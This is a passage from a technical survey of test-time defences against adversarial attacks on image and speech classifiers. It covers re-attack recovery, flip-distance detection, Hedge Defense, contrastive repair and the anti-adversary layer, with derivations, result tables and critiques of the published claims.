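Re-attacking the selected images recovered the true label at least 91.1% of the time in all 63 combinations of dataset, attack and re-attack, and more than 99% of the time in 47 of them. LocalSearch was the hardest attack to reverse on CIFAR-10, with a recovery rate of about 91%. Its rate was about 94% on MNIST and 98% to 99% on ImageNet. LocalSearch has no mechanism for ending close to the decision boundary.

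The re-attacks were very short. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini–Wagner attack moved the picture by 0.157 on average in ℓ2 length, and DeepFool needed only 0.0003 to turn the label back. For LocalSearch, the figures were 5.8 and 0.019. (The lengths reported for the one-step re-attack, such as 0.006 against FGSM, do not fit the listed settings. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an increment of 0.001 per pixel already has a length of 0.055.)

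The method restores the correct label without restoring the original image. When DeepFool was used to correct LocalSearch attacks on ImageNet, its perturbation was almost orthogonal to the direction back to the clean image, with a cosine of 0.001. The corrected image was still about 6.4 away from the clean one, yet its label was right in 98.7% of cases. The derivation assumes that the re-attack retraces the attacker's path, so it does not explain this success. It is enough for a boundary with y to be nearby in some direction the gradient can find.

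A comparison with random noise gives evidence about the shape of that boundary. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each attacked picture and took the majority label. If the boundary were flat, about half the copies would cross it. On ImageNet, with noise of length 1, the vote recovered 98.8% of BIM attacks, so most directions must lead out of the wrong region. They infer that this region bulges into the region of the true label. The vote never recovered more than 42% of LocalSearch attacks, which suggests that the gradient contributes much more against that attack.

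All these attacks stop early. BIM moved CIFAR-10 images by 0.27 on average, compared with 1.74 for a full shift at 8/255. An attacker who uses the full perturbation usually allowed can push an image much deeper into the wrong region.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, show what happens when the attacker goes further. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by their scores on the clean picture and aimed at the second to the fifth. On CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the re-attack, the true label came back at these rates:

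| Attack | 2nd class | 3rd class | 4th class | 5th class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| BIM | 99.4% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 84.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| JSMA | 99.5% | 89.1% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.2% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 82.8% |

Random guessing among the nine other labels would be right 11.1% of the time, so the re-attack is almost useless against the one-step attack on the fifth class. That attack moved the picture by 9.2 on average, compared with 0.27 for Carlini–Wagner. In some of the failed cases that Morimoto and colleagues plotted, a third class lay between the wrong region and the right one. In others, the two regions touched but the gradient led elsewhere.

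The method works on speech as well as images. On ten spoken commands, with 100 recordings of each, it restored at least 97.9% of labels under five gradient-based attacks. The experiment left out attacks that don't use gradients because one of them, LocalSearch, succeeded on only 0.3% of the recordings.

### What false alarms cost

To choose which inputs to re-attack, Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with the detector from *Attack as Defense*, which compares the effort a second attack takes with the effort measured on known examples. On CIFAR-10, with BIM for both detection and re-attack, the combination gave the right label to 88.8% of attacked pictures and 86.6% of clean ones. The figure for clean pictures equals the share that the detector did not flag, because every false alarm turns a correct label into a wrong one.

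These rates imply that the defence helps only if more than about 13% of inputs are attacks, assuming that the classifier labels every clean picture correctly and that every attack succeeds. If a share q of inputs are attacks, accuracy is 1 − q without the defence and 0.888q + 0.866(1 − q) with it. A more cautious detector, based on an attack that sees only labels, let through 96.4% of clean pictures, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. However, the combination then recovered only about 74% of attacked pictures, mainly because the detector missed many of them.

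The one-step attack, FGSM, was again the hardest to handle. The BIM detector caught 81.2% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, and the combination labelled 63.1% correctly, or about 78% of those caught. In the earlier experiment, which used a different classifier and different attack settings, the rate for FGSM was 99%.

### Where the Carlini–Wagner attack ends

The informal derivation takes it for granted that the attacker ends up next to the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues prove this for successful ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attacks, in the limit of many iterations. Starting from the clean input x, the attacker looks for a point u that minimises

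F(u) = ‖u − x‖² + A · f(u), with f(u) = max{z_y(u) − max_{i≠y} z_i(u), 0}

Here f is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label, or zero if another label scores higher. The weight A sets how much the attacker prioritizes changing the label over keeping the change to the input small.

In the one-dimensional example from the last section, the margin is 4z and the positive clean input is at z = 1, so

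F(z) = (z − 1)² + A · max(4z, 0)

To the left of zero, the label has already changed and only the first term remains. Its slope, 2(z − 1), is negative there, so descent moves the input back to the right. To the right of zero, the slope is 2(z − 1) + 4A. If A is above ½, this is positive near zero and descent moves the input to the left, so the attack settles at zero, on the boundary. If A is below ½, the attack settles at 1 − 2A, where the label is still "positive", so it fails.

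The slope jumps from −2 to −2 + 4A at zero, so no ordinary gradient exists there. Frank Clarke's generalised gradient is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close to a point. At zero, this set is the interval from −2 to −2 + 4A, which includes zero, so the boundary counts as a stationary point. ReLU networks can have such kinks wherever two of their linear pieces meet.

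The descent lemma does not apply at a kink, because no smoothness constant L exists there, and gradient descent with a constant step size need not converge. With A = 1 and a step size of 0.25, for example, the attack can hop between −1/3 and 1/3 for ever. Rottmann and colleagues therefore use step sizes α_k that shrink to zero under two conditions:

Σ α_k = ∞ and Σ α_k² < ∞

Their experiments with a two-dimensional example use α_k = 1/(100 + k), which meets both. The effect of a step with generalised gradient G_k on the squared distance to a point x* shows why both matter:

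‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² = ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2α_k⟨G_k, x_k − x*⟩ + α_k²‖G_k‖²

The last term is the overshoot. If the gradients stay bounded and Σ α_k² is finite, the total overshoot over all steps is also finite. Because the step sizes sum to infinity, they don't shrink too quickly for the attack to reach its destination.

With these steps, an existing theorem shows that the attack converges to a stationary point if the stationary points are isolated from one another. Rottmann and colleagues prove that they are isolated for a large enough A when the gradients of the pieces meeting at the point are linearly independent. The limit of a successful attack must lie on the boundary, because inside the wrong region f is zero and the gradient of F is 2(u − x), which vanishes only at the clean input, outside that region. The limit may not be the nearest boundary point, so the attack may move the input farther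 than necessary and still end right beside a boundary.

### Why the second attack stays nearby

Let x* be the limit of the first attack, and suppose the attacker stops at x', within a small distance ρ of x*. The defender then runs a Carlini–Wagner attack from x', minimising

‖u − x'‖² + B · f₂(u)

where f₂ is the lead of the assigned label a, again cut off at zero. This counter attack stops as soon as the label changes. Theorem 3 of Rottmann and colleagues states that it never gets further than 3ρ from x*, so it moves the input by less than 4ρ in total.

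To prove this, take a point u that still has the label a and lies between 2ρ and 3ρ from x*. The gradient there is G = 2(u − x') + Bg, where g is the gradient of f₂. Both parts lead the next step inward. If f₂ is linear on a piece containing both u and x*, then

⟨g, u − x*⟩ = f₂(u) − f₂(x*) = f₂(u) > 0

For the other part, expanding the squares gives

2⟨u − x', u − x*⟩ = ‖u − x'‖² + ‖u − x*‖² − ‖x* − x'‖² ≥ ρ² + 4ρ² − ρ² = 4ρ²

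Let c and C be the smallest and largest norms of g on the pieces that touch the boundary. With B = 8ρ/c, the norm of G is at most 8ρ(1 + C/c). Putting these bounds into the formula for the squared distance shows that a step brings u closer to x* whenever

α < 1 / (8(1 + C/c)²)

Such a step is also too short to jump across the shell from 2ρ to 3ρ, so the counter attack can't escape. Rottmann and colleagues state the limit with 16 in place of 8. Their printed estimate of the inner product is looser and would only justify a limit with 48, but the direct calculation confirms that their limit is safe. Either way, the steps may have to be tiny. If the steepest piece is 100 times as steep as the shallowest, α must be below about 1/82,000.

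The assumption that g is never zero is mild, because it only needs to hold on the pieces that touch x*. The lead of a is zero at x*, so if a piece touching x* were flat, a would be exactly tied everywhere on that piece. The plateau in the last section's example could block recovery because it lay away from the boundary, and an attacker who converges to the boundary never stops on such a plateau.

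The assumption about linear pieces is more demanding. The pieces that meet at x* must cover the whole ball of radius 3ρ. A network with M ReLU units can have up to 2^M pieces, so this ball may be extremely small, and the attacker must continue until the distance from x' to x* is at most a third of the ball's radius. With more than two classes, f₂ also has kinks wherever two rivals of a are tied, which may make the ball even smaller. Most importantly, the attacker decides when to stop, and the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who stops early or aims deeper.

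Rottmann and colleagues conclude that the length of the counter attack's move can be used to detect attacked inputs. As the first attack runs longer, ρ and the length of this move both shrink to zero, while a clean input stays a fixed distance from the boundary. They measure the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked input needs a shorter move than a random clean one, and show that it tends to 1 under their assumptions.

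### What recovery needs in addition

The counter attack can stay near x* without crossing the boundary. If f₂ is linear on the assigned label's side of the ball, a B slightly larger than 8ρ/c is enough to ensure that it crosses. Each step then lowers the lead of label a by at least αc(Bc − 8ρ), and because the step sizes sum to infinity, the lead must eventually disappear.

The label on the other side also has to be y. Rottmann and colleagues build this into their definitions by making the counter attack's target region part of the region with the original label. This is always true with two classes, but with ten, an input that leaves the region of a could enter that of a third class. Recovery therefore requires that only the labels a and y occur within 3ρ of x*.

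This condition is easier to meet than it looks when the attack is untargeted. The attack stops where y loses its lead, so y is one of the classes tied at x*. Suppose that y and a both score at least Δ above every other class there, and that the gap between any two scores changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then no third class can have the top score within a distance Δ/K of x*. If 3ρ < Δ/K, a counter attack that crosses the decision boundary restores y.

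A targeted attack instead stops once the target class has the highest score, whichever class had it before. By then, a third class may already score higher than y. The counter attack then returns the input to that third class, and further iterations by the attacker don't restore y.

The experiments are consistent with this difference. Rottmann and colleagues could map the linear pieces and check their assumptions on a two-dimensional problem with two classes and a network of eight hidden units. Every counter attack that started within ρ of x* ended within 3ρ, even where the pieces did not cover the ball. The share of inputs that returned to their original class approached 100% as the first attack ran longer.

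The assumptions could not be checked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under an untargeted ℓ2 attack, 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 486 of 500 ImageNet images returned to their original class. A targeted attack lowered the return rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.94% to 73.32%, but was slightly easier to detect. When the attack and the defence both used ℓ2 attacks, detection AUROC was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet.

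### The flip-distance rule

The counter-attack detectors use thresholds chosen from examples, but a robust radius allows a provable rule. If a perturbation smaller than r changes an input's label, that input cannot be a clean input with robust radius r.

To apply the rule, the defender needs a radius r₀ within which every clean input is known to keep its label. If the counter attack flips the label within r₀, this proves that someone has changed the input, even if the counter attack hasn't found the nearest boundary. Failing to find a flip doesn't prove that the input is clean, because a better counter attack might have found one.

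If the defender could find the nearest boundary every time, the rule would also catch every successful attack up to a certain size. Moving x' back towards x by ‖δ‖ − r takes it to the edge of the robust neighbourhood, so the label flips within about

‖δ‖ − r ≤ ε − r₀

This is less than r₀ whenever ε is less than 2r₀, so a classifier with robust radius r₀ yields a detector for attacks up to almost twice that size. This is consistent with the link Tramèr proved between detection and classification.

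In the one-dimensional example, r₀ = 1. With ε = 1.2, an attacker can move the positive input to −0.2, and the rule flags it because the label flips within 0.2. The rule also flags the negative input when it is moved to −0.8, although its label is still correct, so the rule can detect tampering but cannot determine which label is right.

On an ordinary network, a useful r₀ may not exist. When Rottmann and colleagues chose the most accurate threshold for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 191 of 5,000 clean pictures flipped below it, and 197 of 5,000 attacked pictures did not. A flip below that threshold is good evidence of an attack but not proof. Proof would require a threshold below every clean picture's flip distance, which would miss more attacks.

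An attacker allowed a larger perturbation can evade the rule. If ε is 2.2, the attacker can move the positive input to −1.2. The nearest label change is then 1.2 away, further than r₀, so the input passes as clean with the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence parameter that makes the wrong class lead by a chosen amount, and a lead of 4.8 puts the input at −1.2. Rottmann and colleagues set this parameter to zero and left other values to future work, though they expected such attacks to remain detectable.

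One-step attacks can overshoot the boundary even when they aren't designed to, because they compute the gradient only once. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Morimoto and colleagues, the four versions of the *Attack as Defense* detector caught 52% to 84% of FGSM attacks, compared with 97% to 100% of Carlini–Wagner attacks.

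## Choosing a direction without trusting any label

A defender who pushes every input away from its assigned label can lose more correct labels than they recover. Wu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The network labelled 8,492 clean test pictures correctly, and a PGD attack made it mislabel 2,908 of them. A second PGD attack, which pushed each picture away from its assigned label, restored the true label on 1,928 of those 2,908. It also replaced the correct label on 2,551 of the 5,584 pictures on which the first attack had failed, for a net loss of 623 correct labels.

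In the same experiment, the second attack changed 99% of the wrong labels but only 46% of the right ones. Wu and colleagues' method, Hedge Defense, raises the loss for all classes at once and relies on this difference.

### Random noise as a baseline

The simplest direction that relies on no label is a random one. Wu and colleagues first tried adding uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel to attacked images. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37% under FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, but accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

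On the TRADES network, noise raised accuracy from 58.15% to 65.48% under DeepFool, but only from 55.83% to 56.03% under PGD. FAB and DeepFool stop close to the boundary, where noise has a fair chance of moving the input back across it. Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, is similarly fragile because it stops as soon as it succeeds, while PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

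Noise also has some theoretical support. In 2020, Pal and Vidal analysed a game in which the attacker and the defender each add a perturbation, and the classifier is linear around the input. If the defender must choose without seeing the input, uniform noise is an optimal reply to a gradient attack. A real defender sees x', and Hedge Defense is designed to use it.

### Raising the loss of every class

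Let n be the number of classes. Hedge Defense looks for a point u within ε_d of x' that maximises the summed loss

S(u) = J(u, 1) + J(u, 2) + … + J(u, n)

It starts at a random point in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around x'. It then takes 20 steps of 4/255 along the sign of ∇S, projecting back into the ball after each one, and outputs the label of the last point. This takes about as much computation as a 20-step PGD attack.

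Since J(u, k) is −log p_k, the sum can be rewritten as

S(u) = n · KL(uniform ‖ p) + n log n

where KL(uniform ‖ p) is the average over the classes of log((1/n)/p_k). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when every class has probability 1/n and positive otherwise. (The paper prints a smaller constant at the end, which makes no difference to where the maximum lies.) With ten classes, S is lowest at the uniform prediction, where it is about 23. Climbing S therefore moves the input away from an undecided prediction, without specifying which class should win.

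Wu and colleagues note that attacked inputs usually get less confident predictions than clean ones, so moving an input towards higher confidence may recover the clean input's label. They also ran the procedure backwards, descending S, which is an attack that needs no label. It cut the normally trained network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%, but the TRADES network's only from 84.92% to 79.97%.

Their main explanation is that adversarial training keeps the true class stable around each training image, so the true class should end up with a smaller local Lipschitz constant than the false ones. If the defender attacks all classes with the same steps, the steep false classes should be weakened the most. In terms of the general argument, they claim that ∇S has a positive cosine with the descent direction of the true-label loss whenever the true class is flatter.

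### The one-dimensional model

To support the slope explanation, Wu and colleagues prove recovery in a model with two classes and a single number t as the input. The true label is "positive" for t above zero and "negative" for t below. With a slope of 1 for the true class and 5 for the false class, the two scores are

f₊(t) = t if t > 0, and 5t if t < 0

f₋(t) = −5t if t > 0, and −t if t < 0

The difference f₊ − f₋ is 6t everywhere, so these scores give the right label. Both the attacker and the defender may move the input by up to 0.5. The model leaves out clean inputs within 0.5 of zero, so no attack can move an input across the true boundary.

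The learned classifier has a small error that subtracts 1.2 from f₊ and leaves f₋ unchanged, which shifts the boundary from 0 to 0.2. The classifier still labels every clean input correctly, but an attacker can now fool it on clean inputs between 0.5 and 0.7.

Take a clean input at 0.6. The attacker lowers the true class's score by moving left, to 0.1. The defender then lowers the sum of the two scores. To the right of zero, this sum has slope 1 − 5 = −4, so the defender moves right by 0.5, which restores the original position:

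| Stage | Position | Learned score for "positive" | Learned score for "negative" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 | positive, correct |
| After the attack | 0.1 | −1.1 | −0.5 | negative, wrong |
| After the defence | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 | positive, correct |

An input that nobody has attacked comes to no harm either. From 0.6 the defender moves it to 1.1, further from the boundary.

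The proof works because the summed slope changes sign at zero. Subtracting a constant from f₊ moved the decision boundary to 0.2 but left the kinks in both scores at zero, so the learned slopes still mark the true boundary exactly. The defender could read the correct label from the sign of the slope at 0.1 without moving the input.

Suppose instead that the error shifts both scores sideways by 0.2, moving the kinks along with the boundary. The decision boundary is again at 0.2, and the true class is still the flatter one at every clean input. But at 0.1 the summed slope is now 5 − 1 = 4, so the defender moves left to −0.4 and the label stays wrong. A flatter true class is therefore not enough for recovery, even in this model. The error that moved the boundary must also have left the slopes unchanged.

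Swapping the two slopes reverses the result, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the true class has slope 5 and the false class slope 1, the sum has slope 4 to the right of zero. The defender then moves the attacked input from 0.1 to −0.4, which increases the lead of the wrong label, "negative", from 0.6 to 3.6. The defender also moves a clean, correctly labelled input from 0.6 to 0.1, where it gets the wrong label. If the slopes are equal, the sum is flat and the input stays where it is.

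### How the softmax changes the direction

The model adds up raw scores, whereas Hedge Defense adds up cross-entropy losses. This matters because the softmax ties the classes together. Differentiating the summed loss gives

∇S = Σ (n·p_k − 1) ∇z_k

so a step up S raises the score of every class whose probability is above 1/n and lowers the others. The assigned label has the highest probability of all, so its score has the largest positive weight. The contribution of the assigned label's own score therefore works in favour of that label, whether it is right or wrong.

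With two classes, S depends only on the size of the margin and grows with it, so increasing S in small steps widens the lead of whichever label is ahead at the starting point. In the worked example, the defender's ball runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and the learned boundary is at 0.2. The random start lands to the right of the boundary with probability 0.4, and the steps then lead to 0.6 and the correct label. Otherwise they lead to −0.4 and the wrong label. The random start alone would also succeed 40% of the time, so the 20 gradient steps don't raise the success rate. Without the random start, the defence would always fail on this input.

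Any advantage over noise must come from further classes. Suppose the assigned label has probability 0.45, the true label 0.40 and a third class 0.15. The weights in ∇S are then 0.35, 0.20 and −0.55. Along some line through x', let the three scores have slopes −2, 0.5 and −3. The slope of S is

0.35 × (−2) + 0.20 × 0.5 + (−0.55) × (−3) = 1.05

The defender moves in the positive direction, and the true label's score becomes the highest after a distance of about 0.05. If the third score has slope −1 instead of −3, the total is −0.05, so the defender moves the other way and strengthens the wrong label. In both cases the true class has the flattest score of the three, but recovery depends on the third class, which is neither the assigned label nor the true one.

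The formula also suggests that Hedge Defense should fail completely when an attacker makes the classifier confident in a wrong label. If that label has a probability close to 1, its weight is nearly n − 1 and every other class has a weight near −1. Each step then increases the wrong label's lead over every other class.

### Results for Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues tested the defence on 25 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, mostly taken from RobustBench, and on one normally trained network. They used nine attacks, all with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The "worst case" row counts a picture as correct only if its label survives every one of them. For the most robust network, and for the normally trained one, the accuracies were:

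| Network and test | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust, clean pictures | 91.10% | 90.82% | 90.62% |
| Most robust, PGD | 69.16% | 69.34% | 71.43% |
| Most robust, Square | 71.76% | 77.58% | 83.30% |
| Most robust, AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% |
| Most robust, worst case | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% |
| Normally trained, clean pictures | 94.78% | 91.32% | 91.50% |
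| Normally trained, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normally trained, AutoAttack | 0% | 1.20% | 1.25% |

The headline result is that Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. Worst-case accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and PGD, normally the weaker attack, became stronger than AutoAttack. One likely reason is that AutoAttack by default returns the clean image when it finds no successful attack, as *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) suggests in a later re-evaluation. Hedge Defense rarely causes errors on clean images, but it may well cause them on images that a failed attack has left near the decision boundary.

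On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the most robust network's accuracy rose from 37.29% to 45.00% under AutoAttack and from 37.26% to 39.78% in the worst case. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network's accuracy rose from 33.18% to 38.54% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

Neither noise nor the gradient steps helped the normally trained network against PGD. This fits the slope explanation, since nothing in the network's training favours the true class. It also fits the softmax formula if PGD leaves the network confident in the wrong label. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that attacks one randomly chosen class at each step. On the same network, it reached about 1/n accuracy against PGD, the same as random guessing.

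Wu and colleagues also compared slopes directly on the TRADES network. The false class generally had a larger estimated Lipschitz constant than the true class when Hedge Defense had corrected a wrong label, and a smaller one when it had spoiled a correct label. These measurements are consistent with the explanation, but they come from pictures sorted by outcome, so they do not measure how often a newly attacked picture meets the condition. They also leave out the other eight classes, whose slopes also enter ∇S.

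The defence radius did not need precise tuning. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the TRADES network, any radius from 4/255 to 32/255 gave a clear improvement. As the attack radius grew to 8/255, the defence corrected more labels and spoiled about as many as before. Wu and colleagues warn against an unlimited defence radius, because adversarial training does not flatten the true class far from the clean picture.

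### Tests with an attacker who knows about Hedge Defense

In all of these results, the attacker targeted the undefended network. Wu and colleagues justify this choice by saying that their attacks were much weaker when they included the defence. In one test, they added a single defensive step after every attack step, and robust accuracy rose above 80%. The result shows that this particular attack worked badly, but it is little evidence for the defence, since an attacker can always do better by ignoring it.

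A second test attacked the combined classifier. At each step, the attacker ran the whole defence, computed the gradient of the true-label loss at the point where the defence ended, and applied that gradient to the picture before the defence. The exact gradient also contains second derivatives of S, which Wu and colleagues left out because they found that these were extremely small and required a lot of computation.

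They ran this attack on one network, trained with extra unlabelled pictures. Without the defence, the network's accuracy under an ordinary attack was 63.17%. Hedge Defense raised it to 66.38%, and the attack on the combined classifier lowered it to 65.78%, so most of the gain remained. However, the attack used only one random start of the defence per step, so the gradient varied with the random draw. The attacker could have averaged out this variation by running the defence several times.

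### Repairing the image instead of the prediction

Another way to avoid trusting a label is to use a loss without class labels. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier et al., 2021) does this by drawing on self-supervised learning, which trains a network on tasks made from the images alone.

The task is contrastive. The defender makes several altered versions of a picture by cropping it at random, scaling it back to full size and distorting its colours. A small two-layer network turns the classifier's last layer of features for each version into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The defender trains this network on clean pictures, without changing the classifier, so that versions of the same picture have similar embeddings and versions of different pictures do not.

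Writing v_i for the embedding of version i, the loss for a matching pair i and j is

−log [ exp(cos(v_i, v_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(v_i, v_k)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and τ is a constant, set to 0.2. The sum runs over the matching version and the versions of other pictures. The contrastive loss L_s is the average over matching pairs.

For example, suppose a version has a cosine of 0.9 with its match and 0.1 with each of three versions of other pictures. The loss is then 0.05. If the cosine with its match drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.34.

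Mao and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier also raise this loss, although the attacker doesn't target it. The defender can compute L_s for any incoming picture, having made the versions and knowing which of them match. The defence therefore adds a little noise to x' and then takes 40 gradient steps to lower L_s, keeping the result within 16/255 of x', which is twice the attack radius. The classifier then labels the final picture as usual. Clean pictures go through the same procedure.

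The alignment condition from the general argument applies here too, so steps that reduce L_s help only if they also tend to reduce the true-label loss. There is some reason to expect this, because an attacker has to alter the classifier's features to change its label, and the embeddings depend on the same features. Consistent with this, the defence gave the largest gain when the small network took its input from the classifier's top layer rather than a lower layer.

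### The information argument and its premise

Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Y be the true label, X_a the attacked picture, Y⁽ˢ⁾ the correct answer to the self-supervised task, and Y_a⁽ˢ⁾ the network's answer to that task on the attacked picture. They describe the undefended classifier as predicting Y from X_a and the corrupted answer Y_a⁽ˢ⁾, and the defended classifier as predicting Y from X_a and the correct answer Y⁽ˢ⁾. Strictly, the second prediction should average over all possible repaired pictures, but the defence approximates that average by using only the most probable picture.

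The rest of the proof uses Fano's inequality, which links a predictor's error rate e to how much uncertainty remains about the label. With n classes,

H(Y | information) ≤ −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) + e log(n − 1)

The left-hand side is the entropy of Y given the predictor's input. The right-hand side grows with the error rate e as long as the predictor does better than chance, so the remaining uncertainty sets a minimum error rate. If that entropy is 1.0 nats with ten classes, no predictor can be right more than about 78.3% of the time. Another 0.1 nats of information about the label raises this limit to about 81.1%.

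The theorem states that the defence strictly raises the ceiling if I(Y; Y⁽ˢ⁾ | X_a) > 0, that is, if the correct answer to the self-supervised task carries information about the label that the attacked picture lacks. Mao and colleagues argue that an attack destroys some of the information shared by the two tasks, so the correct self-supervised answer can restore it. They do not measure I(Y; Y⁽ˢ⁾ | X_a).

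The premise looks false for their own defence. The correct answer is a list of which versions come from the same picture. The defender draws up that list when making the versions, and it would be the same whether the picture showed a cat or a lorry. The defence otherwise uses only x' itself, random choices, other pictures and networks trained beforehand. Given x', none of these provides further information about the true label y. Processing x' cannot add information about y either, so the defence does not change how well a perfect predictor could do.

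The method may still work, because a real network falls well short of the best possible prediction from x', and the argument wrongly treats the network's output as that best prediction. Descending L_s may move the picture to a region where the network uses the remaining information better. Whether it does depends on how the two losses are related near x', which information theory does not determine. Even if the premise were true, the theorem would only raise an upper limit on accuracy, which a given network may not approach.

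### Results for the contrastive defence

Mao and colleagues added the defence to networks that others had trained adversarially. The table gives results for the most robust network they tested on each dataset. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The attack radius was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

| Dataset | PGD, no defence | PGD, with defence | AutoAttack, no defence | AutoAttack, with defence |
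|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.30% | 64.64% | 60.22% | 67.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.87% | 31.21% | 27.59% | 33.16% |
| SVHN | 55.69% | 62.40% | 53.61% | 65.50% |
| ImageNet | 28.52% | 31.32% | not tested | not tested |

(The choice of most robust network goes by AutoAttack on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two other networks did slightly better without the defence under some attacks.)

The gains under AutoAttack are again much larger than under PGD, and the default setting that returns clean pictures after a failed attack affects these figures too. Under PGD, the gains on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points across six networks. One network improved only from 63.64% to 63.69% against 200 steps of the basic iterative method.

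The defence helped more against attacks that exceeded the usual radius, and on SVHN its advantage grew to as much as 14.1 points. It often lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and the loss grew with the defence radius, but random noise gave a worse tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

The contrastive defence differs most strikingly from Hedge Defense on a network without adversarial training. The supplement to *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* reports that the defence raised such a network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0% to 34.4%. The gradient of L_s does not necessarily favour a confident wrong label, whereas the gradient of the summed loss automatically does. The two papers used different networks and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable, and the attacker in this test again ignored the defence.

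Like the re-attacks of Morimoto and colleagues, the defence did not fully restore the attacked pictures. Mao and colleagues compared the classifier's features for the clean, attacked and repaired versions of each picture. On average, the repair reduced the distance to the clean features by only about 10%.

### An attacker who protects the contrastive loss

An attacker who knows about this defence can try to leave it nothing to repair. Mao and colleagues considered an attacker who maximises

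J(x', y) − λ L_s(x')

so that the picture fools the classifier while its contrastive loss stays low. The weight λ sets how much of the effort goes into hiding from the defence. In the supplement, *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* gives these figures for the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, with 50 attack steps:

| λ | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
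|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.30% | 64.64% |
| 1 | 65.38% | 66.72% |
| 4 | 70.60% | 70.55% |
| 10 | 74.42% | 73.19% |

From λ = 4 on, the defence does slight harm, so the attacker has neutralised it. But by then the attack is much weaker, and the defended network does worst at λ = 0, when the attacker ignores the defence. Raising the number of steps to 500 on another network gave the same result. Mao and colleagues conclude that the attacker loses whether or not the attack takes the defence into account, and they treat λ = 0 as the optimal attack in their other experiments.

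This conclusion holds only for attacks of this form. The attacker keeps L_s low at x' but never computes where the 40 defensive steps will take the picture. An attack can fool the defended classifier without a low loss at x', as long as the picture still has a wrong label when the steps end. Mao and colleagues considered the most direct attack on the combined classifier, which alternates between the defender's steps and the attacker's, but did not try it because they expected unstable gradients.

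## Pushing the input further into the label it was given

Hedge Defense strengthens a confident wrong label as a side effect. Alfarra and colleagues designed their anti-adversary layer to raise the classifier's confidence in the assigned label, whether or not that label is right. The layer is meant to act during an attack, while the label is still correct. An attacker typically lowers the true label's probability in small steps, and the layer pushes the input the other way before the classifier answers.

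### The anti-adversary layer

Let a be the label that the undefended network, the base classifier, assigns to the incoming input x'. The layer starts at u₀ = x' and takes a few sign steps down the loss for a:

u_{k+1} = u_k − η · sign(∇J(u_k, a))

The system then returns the classifier's output at the last point. The label a stays fixed during the steps, and the system treats clean and attacked inputs the same way. Most experiments use two steps of 0.15 per pixel. The algorithm sets no defence radius, so a pixel can move by 0.3, more than nine times the usual attack radius of 8/255. Two steps require three forward and two backward passes, and the layer needs no training.

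Alfarra and colleagues argue that the layer can't make a correct label wrong, because it only raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already gave. With two classes, this is true whenever the loss for the given label a falls. With more classes, it is certain only if the loss ends below log 2. If the probabilities of three classes go from 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the loss for the first class falls, but the second class becomes the most probable. Such changes seem to be rare. In the published tests, the layer never lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than one percentage point, and often didn't lower it at all.

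A defence that changes no labels has no effect on any robust radius. The wrongly labelled inputs within the attacker's reach are still there, so the defence can help only by making them harder to find.

### The case for slowing attackers down

Resistance to black-box attacks can still be useful. Alfarra and colleagues point out that commercial services such as IBM Watson, Azure and BigML tend not to disclose how their models work. An attacker without inside knowledge must use a black-box attack, which submits inputs and learns from the answers. Alfarra and colleagues regard an attacker with full knowledge of the defence as the least realistic case, and they prefer the classifier that better resists black-box attacks when two do equally well in the worst case. A layer that needs no retraining and barely reduces clean accuracy would be an easy way to get this advantage.

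Queries also cost money. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, note that Google's image-recognition service charged $1.50 per thousand queries, and that some earlier attacks might have cost up to $150 per image. Their own attack, SimBA, is much cheaper. It picks a random pixel and colour channel, adds a fixed amount, and keeps the change if the true label's probability falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount. It stops when the label changes. (A variant changes low-frequency wave patterns instead of single pixels.)

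On ImageNet, the pixel version of SimBA needed a median of 944 queries per picture, or about $1.42 at Google's price. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks. Alfarra and colleagues chose SimBA for their theory because it is simple and popular.

### The two theorems

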